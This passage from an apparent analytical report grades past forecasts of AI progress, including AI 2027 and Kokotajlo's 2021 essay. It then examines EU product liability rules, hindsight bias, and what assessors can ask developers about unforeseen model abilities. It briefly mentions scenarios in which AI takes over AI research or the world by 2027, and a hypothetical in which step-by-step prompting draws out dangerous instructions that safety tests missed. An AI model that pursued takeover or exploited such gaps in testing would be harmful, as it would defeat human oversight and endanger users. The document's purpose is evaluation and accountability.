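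Readers therefore need to see a correct prediction alongside the same person's other predictions. Someone who made 20 such claims and got one right by luck would probably have got the other 19 wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These are its own grades, but it publishes its whole record, so anyone can check them.

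AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argues that industry leaders have a poor record of prediction, citing years of excessive optimism about self-driving cars. It suggests a systematic analysis of insiders' predictions. Until someone does one, that claim rests on selected examples.

### Gwern's forecasts for 2023 and 2024

Gwern, probably the best-known essayist on scaling, deserves no credit for foreseeing GPT-3 and claims none. Before it appeared, he expected the returns to scaling to shrink, and *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) quotes him as admitting that the case for getting intelligence out of text prediction "never struck me as convincing". He also thought, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race". This was clearly wrong, and two years later he was listing the organisations that had built their own versions.

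That list comes from *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022), which he wrote in May 2022 with forecasts for the next two years. He has since added notes in brackets, some of them dated 2025, on how the forecasts turned out. He gave no probabilities. These are the main items that someone can grade:

| Forecast, May 2022 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and training models on their own output will bring further large gains. | Both did. | Right |
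| Large companies will fear bad publicity too much to give users direct access to their models. | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its rivals followed. | Wrong |
| Video will be the next medium that AI can generate. | OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024. | Right |
| Someone will get around to generating music. | Suno and Udio did. | Right, but with no date |
| No dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, will have more parameters than PaLM. | Meta's largest in 2024 had 405 billion, against PaLM's 540 billion, but many companies stopped publishing sizes. | Mostly right, as far as outsiders can tell |
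| The largest image models will resist images altered to mislead them. | Gwern's 2025 note calls this unproven. | Not confirmed |
| Models will keep learning naturally if developers train them continuously. | Gwern notes that nobody yet uses this in practice. | Not confirmed |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress. | AI as Normal Technology calls autonomous driving "finally real", though not full automation. | Too pessimistic |

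Some of his other predictions could hardly have turned out wrong. He wrote that a successor to Gato, a DeepMind model trained on hundreds of different tasks, "may or may not" generalise remarkably. He also predicted that fully trained models of PaLM's size would show new capabilities, but added that people might not know which ones because so few would be able to experiment with the models. Like the strong scaling hypothesis, this forecast predicts new abilities without naming any.

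The specific ability he came closest to foreseeing was mathematics. Under the heading "Wildcards", he suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to improve abruptly, because models were getting better at code and step-by-step reasoning while computing power grew. Google announced Minerva's result on MATH the next month, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad three years later. His reasons were good, and they were public when superforecasters judged Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. But he introduced the idea with "Perhaps math?", which was so tentative that it would not have counted against him if progress in mathematics had stalled.

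He calls his forecast about access "the most important wrong prediction", but excuses it on the grounds that ChatGPT's success was a "Sputnik moment" and such moments are impossible to predict. He says no one inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would be.

This claim of unforeseeability is too broad. Nine months before Gwern's forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind turning their models into chatbots during 2022, with customers willing to pay for them and "insane" hype the following year. Kokotajlo didn't foresee that one product would cause the rush, so that detail may well have been unforeseeable. But Gwern was wrong about whether large companies would let the public use their models at all, which Kokotajlo had predicted correctly.

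Gwern also names a surprise that scaling did not help him predict. He writes that in June 2020 nobody expected diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to become the leading method, even though Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had published the basic technique in 2015. Gwern had seen no one even try to explain afterwards why people should have expected its success. If Pezzo's model of hindsight bias is right, the lack of an explanation may be why so few people claimed to have known.

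### A story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published his essay in August 2021. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from his account quickly.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted and graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong, although its totals row differs slightly. The share that was fully right fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent for 2023 and 44 per cent for 2024. The grader was an outsider, but spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and was not wholly independent, having changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who had worked with Kokotajlo on later forecasts.

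Whether such a record could be luck depends heavily on how hard the predictions were and how many people tried. If each of the 35 items had one chance in three of coming true, and they were independent, a guesser would get 19 or more right about 0.9 per cent of the time. Among 200 such guessers, the chance that at least one would do so well is 82 per cent. That falls to about 4 per cent if each item had one chance in four, or if there were only five essays of this kind and the chance per item stayed at one in three. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who used hindsight against him to produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that was more accurate. That is a fair demand, because a commentator who made no predictions could not have got any wrong.

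The three predictions that most impressed the grader were about money and computing, not abilities. Kokotajlo had written that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs within about a year, that companies would build nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would take about $5 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A commenter on the grading estimated that xAI's Grok-2, trained in 2024, took $3 \times 10^{25}$. The prediction that companies would build nothing substantially bigger is open to dispute. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that developers did train some bigger models in 2024.

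For the question of particular abilities, these items matter more:

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Year in the essay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow. | 2022 | Broadly right |
| Models write notes to themselves as they work, but often wander into gibberish. | 2024 | Right method, but OpenAI's o1 made it work well that year |
| Developers concentrate on letting models run longer before they answer. | 2025 | Right |
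| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. | 2025 | A program called Cicero roughly managed this in 2022 |
| AI assistants do serious economic work. | 2026 | Right, but not by the route he described |
| Assistants play video games with their users and chat about them. | 2026 | Not a significant product |

The forecast about notes was remarkable in 2021. Reynolds and McDonell had published their prompts for written reasoning six months before it, and Wei, Wang and colleagues published their measurements five months after it. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was after each existing technology. That kind of argument from public evidence makes a development foreseeable. He also said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The essay still underestimated how well the method would work, and the grader found its capability predictions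 too pessimistic in general.

He was wrong about how assistants would become useful. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. This may help to explain why the essay's main text forecasts powerful assistants but nothing about Olympiad mathematics or breaking into computers, two of the most striking abilities of 2025 and 2026.

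Several predictions about society failed. The essay predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that Kamala Harris would win that year's presidential election. It also predicted that AI propaganda would divide the internet into territories with different ideologies. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", then added that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. If the effect is that hard to detect, he can't count the prediction as a success.

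Praise can obscure a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* announces a later scenario that the blog's author wrote with Kokotajlo and others. It says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right". It immediately withdraws this and lists the errors, but the praise is easier to remember.

The essay also repeated an error in forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on which Kokotajlo largely relied for the falling cost of training. A comment on the grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo quotes a later review of her work and Tom Davidson's. The review found that both were close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated better algorithms, which had improved efficiency by 200 per cent a year, not 30 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent annual growth gives a 3.7-fold gain, while 200 per cent gives a 243-fold gain. Kokotajlo had allowed for a tenfold gain between 2020 and 2025.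 People who expected progress from scale were thus right that it would be fast, but they greatly underestimated how much of it would come from better algorithms.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace it forecast. At 75 per cent of the forecast pace, for example, a development forecast for 12 months after publication would take 16 months.

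They averaged by category to get their overall figure of about 65 per cent, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number and publishing both.

The forecasters' clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults. The best score was 72 per cent when they wrote, and they forecast 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. According to Second Thoughts, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted by that point. The rest of the scenario depends on this speed-up,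 but it is among the hardest quantities to measure, and part of the gap arose because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of its starting value.

Even a benchmark score can depend on how evaluators run the test. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80 per cent on the same software test and judged the forecast remarkably close. The forecasters, unusually, were stricter with themselves than this outside review was. The higher figure probably came from letting the model make several attempts at each problem.

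The grade for forecasts of METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models usually succeed, depends on which forecast one uses. Models progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the forecasters' calculations, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, put reality at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Some of that improvement may be because it no longer counted the old benchmark predictions, including the miss on software faults. The group thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. It called the next section, in which China centralises its AI projects, more of a miss, and said its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

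*AI 2027* forecast one ability well. It predicted that by late 2025 the training that taught an AI to write code and browse the web would "also make it a good hacker". Anthropic gave much the same explanation in 2026 for the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI 2027* had named the ability, its cause and an approximate date about a year in advance. OpenAI was already tracking cyber risk, so the idea wasn't new, but the reasoning was public and correct.

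Progress can also be slower than *AI 2027* depicted without being slower than the scenario's creators expected. Lifland's own median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, well after the scenario's March 2027. A scenario describes one possible path, not a median forecast. Anyone who grades the scenario as a forecast, or praises it for being nearly right, should distinguish it from what its creators expected.

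### A sceptic's record

Nostalgebraist, or nost, was the practitioner who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in 2020. He wrote his longer case in July 2021 and published it unfinished in November, with notes on what he no longer believed. He set out the argument of the scaling enthusiasts in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data.
2. It may fall until the model has learned every pattern in human text.
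3. A model that had learned every such pattern would have most human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough for affordable increases in scale to make models much more capable.

He accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. If the abilities people care about depend on the last tiny fraction of the loss, a model might need to be enormous to acquire them. The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth step was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and nost thought the tests had exaggerated it. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, he wrote, or the extra size had added little.

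This was a good criticism of the evidence, but his forecasts were much less successful. He expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal" and not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. He was right about the impact, but the claim about smartness is too vague to grade. He also predicted that models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and that little would come of the abstract reasoning they could do. Minerva's score on MATH in 2022 and the Olympiad results of 2025 are strong evidence against that.

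He could reply that he was writing about *larger* models. The smaller version of Minerva, with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, did far better on MATH than anyone had forecast. Mathematical training and better methods must have mattered a great deal, and later reasoning models also depended on new kinds of training. This defence has some force, but if these gains had other causes and so don't refute a sceptic about scale, then advocates of scale can't take full credit for them.

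nost had also written that models almost never gain an ability suddenly, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the only exception he knew. Before publishing, he added that the BIG-Bench team had shown examples of sudden jumps in a livestream that May, two months before he wrote. Likewise, he withdrew a statement that no one knew how to test GPT models properly, because a paper from March 2021 had described a suitable method and he hadn't read it. A sceptic can miss published discoveries as easily as the people who claim surprise.

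His most useful forecast was a warning that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a model can do, because the model is trained to continue text, not to display its abilities. Within months, Wei, Wang and colleagues published strong evidence for this, showing that a different style of prompt more than tripled PaLM's score on school maths problems. An advocate who had expected dramatic results from a larger model would have been right that excitement was coming, but would not have identified better prompting as one of its sources.

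### Memos and money

Some claims of foresight rest on documents that nobody outside the company could have read. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has said in interviews that he wrote an internal document in 2017 about a "big blob of compute". By his account, he argued that progress depends mainly on a few ingredients, such as computation and data, and much less on clever methods. If so, he deserves credit for expecting broad gains before most of the field did. But a list of ingredients gives no reason to expect few-shot translation rather than some other skill.

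The selection problem also affects private documents, since people have little reason to mention the ones that were wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had been too optimistic about how soon AI would match humans generally. Their record should include that mistake as well as their correct expectation about scale.

A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Releasing the text later proves that it existed when the hash was published. But a forecaster could still publish 200 hashes and reveal only the four predictions that came true.

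Kokotajlo handled his own unpublished forecast more convincingly. He had stopped his 2021 essay at 2026, partly because he found the next chapter hard to write. After ChatGPT's release, he disclosed that in his draft AI takes over in 2027. He suspected that many readers had found the published part reasonable without noticing where it led. He revealed the claim years before anyone could check it, at some risk to his reputation, so it deserves to count as a forecast from the date he disclosed it. It will count against him if AI does not take over that year.

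Money is harder to fake than a recollection. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, which was an extraordinary sum for a single model in 2020. OpenAI would hardly have spent it without some hope of broad improvement. But a bet can make sense even when the gambler expects to lose. If the cost is $C$ and success would be worth $V$, the bet is worthwhile when the probability of success, $p$, satisfies

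$$p > \frac{C}{V}.$$

If OpenAI thought success would be worth $100 million, a chance of just over 5 per cent was enough to justify the spending. A failed experiment would also have taught the company something, which lowers the threshold. The spending therefore shows that OpenAI took the possibility of large gains seriously, but not that it thought them likely.

OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 is even weaker evidence of which gains the company expected. It would have spent the same amount on a model that turned out to be good at translation and bad at arithmetic, or the reverse. The evidence on whether OpenAI expected the model to learn from a prompt is the speculation in the GPT-2 paper.

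Successful bets also attract more attention than failed ones. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls his interest in using computation to search automatically for better network designs, and concludes that this work was a waste compared with enlarging a standard model. The researchers who pursued automated search had also bet on computation. OpenAI's achievement was choosing a better use for it, which looks much easier now than it did in 2019.

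In the same essay, Gwern remarks that within half a year of GPT-3, researchers were scrambling to explain how "they had predicted it all along". This is one observer's testimony, written well over a year later, and he names nobody. He had also publicly championed scaling in the meantime, so latecomers who claimed foresight were competing with him for credit. He does not always report other people's views carefully, either. He cites the title of nost's 2020 review, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", as an example of the general scorn for the model, but nost explains that the paper's tests disappointed him, and compares the model to a superintelligent alien examined while it was drunk.

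## What the law treats as knowable, and what an assessor can ask

More is at stake in court than when a commentator exaggerates his own foresight and gains a little reputation. A company that persuades a court that nobody could have known of a danger may avoid paying the people it injured, and the inspector who certified the product may escape blame. Judges have therefore had to decide what "could not have been known" means, and they have defined it more precisely than most writers on AI.

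### The development risks defence

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant was careless. Under European product liability law, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

The producer can still avoid liability in a few ways, including the development risks defence. Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exempts a producer that proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. *Development risks defence in the digital age* (2024) traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in unborn children, and questions whether the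 defence should still apply now that products increasingly contain AI.

The Directive replaces a 1985 law. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), the Directive's thirteenth recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

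People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If a defective chatbot helped a criminal break into a hospital's network, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use these rules to recover the cost of its computers. The criminal's role would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

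Under the 1985 law, the test was what people knew when the producer put the product into circulation. The new law also mentions the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send updates has control. The added period could matter a great deal for commercial language models, because developers usually run them on computers they control. If a developer released a model in January, someone published a flaw in it in March, and the flaw caused an injury in June, the developer probably could not rely on the flaw having been unknown in January.

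Article 18 lets member states refuse the defence. A country whose law already makes producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exception must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific categories of product. The country may also have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion. In principle, a country could withdraw the defence only for certain AI products.

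### How far knowledge has to travel

The old law contained nearly the same defence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), Case C-300/95, the Commission complained to the European Court of Justice that Britain had weakened the law by excusing a producer if a maker of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that companies could then point to the usual precautions in their industry, which would turn strict liability into liability for carelessness.

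The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission cited no British judgment that had read the law in this way. It also explained that the defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge of the time, regardless of industry practice or what the producer actually knew. That knowledge must have been accessible, but the Court left national courts to decide what counts as accessible.

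Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, thought that a single isolated opinion that a product may be dangerous is enough to make the risk foreseeable, since a lone opinion sometimes becomes the accepted one. But producers must have had a realistic chance of learning of it. Using an example from the Commission, he wrote that it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for not knowing of a study that a researcher in Manchuria published in a local Chinese-language journal that never left the region. An English judgment, *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), quotes his opinion at length and treats it as the law.

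Mr Justice Burton, who decided the English case, was not sure how to apply this. He said Manchuria would be a bad example if the region were renowned for the product, perhaps yoghurt. He suggested that inaccessible knowledge might instead mean unpublished research that a company keeps in its laboratory.

The defence therefore requires a producer to show something close to unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have found the defect with the knowledge then available. Showing that nobody predicted the danger, or that most experts thought it improbable, is not enough, and one accessible warning can defeat the defence.

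### The early reports of written steps

No court has considered the first reports of chain-of-thought prompting, so applying this standard to them is a thought experiment. Suppose the new rules had been in force in August 2020, when a company began to sell a chatbot based on GPT-3. In the company's tests, which asked for direct answers, the chatbot could not give working instructions for anything dangerous, so the company left out a safeguard. In 2021 a user asks it to work through a problem step by step, follows the resulting instructions and is burned. The company replies that nobody could have known that written steps would bring out an ability its tests had missed.

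The imageboard posts of July 2020 are the hardest to classify. They were in English and open to everyone, so they were far easier to reach than a journal in Manchuria. But they were anonymous game transcripts, and the method had no name that anyone could search for. The Advocate General wanted to include everything "in the information circuit of the scientific community", and the posts were probably outside it. Burton's remark about yoghurt supports treating the posts as knowable, because the players of AI Dungeon were an obvious source of news about what GPT-3 could do.

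Zachary Robertson's LessWrong post is easier to call accessible, because it carried his name and had GPT-3 in its title. Reynolds and McDonell's February 2021 paper was plainly accessible, because it was in English, free to read and part of the academic literature. They had found Robertson's post and KaryoKleptid's tweets, which shows that outsiders could find the informal reports, though not that every developer would have found them.

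The knowledge must have been accessible, and it must also have made the defect discoverable. These texts described a gain in ability, but none included a warning that a safety test might miss something dangerous. The closest was Gwern's public reminder in July 2020 that a failed test proves little. In the Advocate General's view, one isolated opinion is enough. The company's defence would probably fail for an injury after February 2021, and it might well fail for an earlier one.

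Read literally, the rule might almost never excuse the developer of a language model. A defect in a drug may stay hidden until someone invents a new test, but anyone can discover what a model can do by typing the right prompt. A court would presumably not read the rule so literally, since nobody can try every prompt. It would have to ask whether anything known at the time pointed towards the prompts that mattered. Earlier work did point towards prompts that elicit written steps, because Ling and colleagues had trained a network in 2017 to write out its reasoning.

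### What developers must try to foresee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a looser phrase, "reasonably foreseeable", and applies it before anything has gone wrong. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They will also have to estimate the risks of both intended use and such misuse, and take account of what they learn after release.

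For general-purpose models, the phrase appears in the definition of systemic risk. This is large-scale risk from the most capable models, arising from their reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers use state-of-the-art methods to try to make a model do harmful things. A developer who tested a model only by prompting it for immediate answers would have struggled to meet that standard at any time since 2022.

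"Foreseeable" here describes harm, not abilities. A developer may be unable to predict how large a model must be to learn to find software flaws, but can easily foresee what criminals would do with a model that had learned to. Actual harm also counts, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

A breach of the Act might also matter in a liability case, because under Article 10 of the European Union's Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

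### A flood, before and after

When courts judge what was knowable before an accident, they already know what went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgments of negligence. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides, based on a famous American case. In the recording, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge. Boats stopped running in winter because the river froze, so the bridge would not need an operator to let them through, but an operator could raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river.

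Some students heard a planning meeting at which the city had not yet decided whether to hire a bridge operator. The others heard a trial held after the city had decided against hiring one, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions.

American courts often judge a precaution by a formula from Judge Learned Hand. The precaution is reasonable if

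$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is its cost, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the loss. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so the city needed one only if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or 8.3 per cent of them, though the new bridge gave ice and debris an extra place to lodge.

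At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24 per cent) wanted to hire an operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one. Because the groups were small, the real figure at the trial could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 54 percentage points higher than at the planning meeting.

The judge also warned about half the students at the trial that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to consider how events might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, with 56.0 per cent of those students holding the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of the rest. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that jurors might have to write the alternatives down, as people had done in the experiments where the method worked. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful and calls his own instruction promising.

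Unlike a real jury, the students did not deliberate, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this would be equally bad for a city that had to defend a sensible decision.

Knowing the outcome should sometimes change a judgment. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of the earlier risk. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent, which averages 12.5 per cent. A flood in the first year makes the higher figure four times as likely as the lower one and raises the average to 17 per cent. The juror has learned something about the river, but the city did not have that evidence when it made its decision,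 so the juror should not hold the city to the new figure.

### Two ways to be wrong

The drawbridge experiment suggests that people who know an accident happened are too quick to blame. Someone who believes AI abilities are unpredictable because many reports say so may instead be too quick to excuse. We can't assume these errors cancel out, since they may affect different cases. A jury that has just heard from an injured patient is in much the same position as the students in the experiment. An official who relies on the developer's account of what anyone could have known is more likely to excuse too quickly.

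Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) makes the best case for leniency. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, and there had been warnings about the seals. He argues that without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious to prevent the disaster, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. A lawyer who already knows about chain of thought can likewise pick out the one forum post that mattered. In 2020 the post was one of many claims about GPT-3, and several readers who tried Robertson's method could not reproduce his results.

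Following up a warning about a language model can take little work. If 500 people a year published a prompt that they said revealed a hidden ability, and each prompt took half a day to check, the work would take 250 days, or about a year of one employee's time. A company that spends millions of dollars on training can afford that. It has a stronger case for not following up when a warning names no prompt, or when checking it would mean training another model.

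A fair investigator would search the old record only with terms that someone might have chosen before the event. They would also count equally credible warnings about events that never happened, because those show how burdensome it would have been to heed them all.

### What to ask a developer

An assessor is anyone who has to judge a model for a government, a customer or a certifying body. When a developer says that an ability was unanticipated, the assessor can ask for the same kind of evidence that was needed to establish the history of in-context learning and chain of thought.

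| Question | What to request | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| What did you forecast, when and with what probability? | All dated forecasts for the model, including the wrong ones | Whether the ability was unpredicted, or considered and thought improbable |
| Where did you look for earlier reports? | Search terms, dates and places, including users' forums | Whether someone had already published the forecast or discovery |
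| How did you try to bring the ability out? | Prompts, tools, further training and the number of attempts | Whether the tests could have found it |
| Does the previous model do it when asked in the same way? | A new test of the old model | Whether the model changed or only the prompt |
| Who was surprised? | Separate written answers from staff, before they compare notes | Whether anyone in the company had expected it |

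Testing the previous model takes little effort and may be the assessor's most informative check. If the old model succeeds with the new prompt, the ability did not come from the new training, and the developer was already selling a model that had it.

The number of attempts matters because failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5 per cent when $p$ is $3/n$. After 100 failures, the success rate could be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. This limit holds only for prompts like the ones the testers tried.

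Developers may prefer not to put forecasts in writing. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a European court to order the disclosure of relevant documents, and a written prediction of the accident would look very bad for the developer. Under the Directive, written forecasts may also leave the developer responsible for more. A customer who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability, but in some cases a modification counts as substantial only if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it.

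A developer cannot regain the development risks defence by staying silent, because the defence depends on what knowledge was accessible, not on what the company believed. A developer that fails to disclose relevant evidence also faces a presumption that its product is defective. Assessors can add to the pressure by treating a missing forecast as a failure to answer the question, rather than as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the capability.

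### Hazards that nobody has named

All these questions concern an ability that someone has already noticed, and better questions can't remove that limit. Before release, an assessor can check whether a developer tested for every hazard on a list, but the list can't include hazards no one has thought of. Anthropic's researchers found that their model could predict reoffending only because they eventually thought to ask it to.

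People can, however, know of a hazard before they can identify it. By the 1970s, doctors knew that blood transfusions sometimes caused what they called non-A, non-B hepatitis, later known as hepatitis C. They thought that 1 to 3 per cent of British blood carried it.

In the English blood case, the suppliers argued that they could not have told which bags carried the infection. According to a summary of the judgment, *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another*, suppliers are liable for a known defect even if they cannot tell which items have it. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C judgment* reports that 114 people were entitled to compensation. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood from a donor who had caught HIV too recently for any test to detect it, according to Burton's judgment.

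On Burton's approach, a developer who warns that new abilities can emerge unpredictably might weaken its defence, because it has shown that it knew of the risk. But the comparison with infected blood is loose, because doctors knew what harm the blood did and roughly how common it was, while a warning about "some new ability" specifies neither the harm nor its likelihood. If a warning that vague were enough to make a risk known, no developer could use the defence.

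A developer could at least estimate how often its lists have missed a serious ability. Suppose it has released ten models, and users later found a serious unlisted ability in three of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, puts the chance that the next model will also have one at $(3+1)/(10+2)$, or 33 per cent. This estimate doesn't show what to test for, but it does justify precautions that work whatever the ability is, such as starting with a small group of users, watching what they do and being able to withdraw the model quickly. An assessor can check all of these without naming a hazard.

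Someone has to bear the cost of dangers that no one could have found. The Commission's first proposal for the 1985 law made producers pay even for defects that nobody could have known about. The defence for such defects was added later, after others had pressed for more protection for producers. Article 18 lets a country return to the original idea, within limits. In a country that did so, the injured person would receive compensation whether or not the developer could have foreseen the danger, so a court would not need to decide that question.
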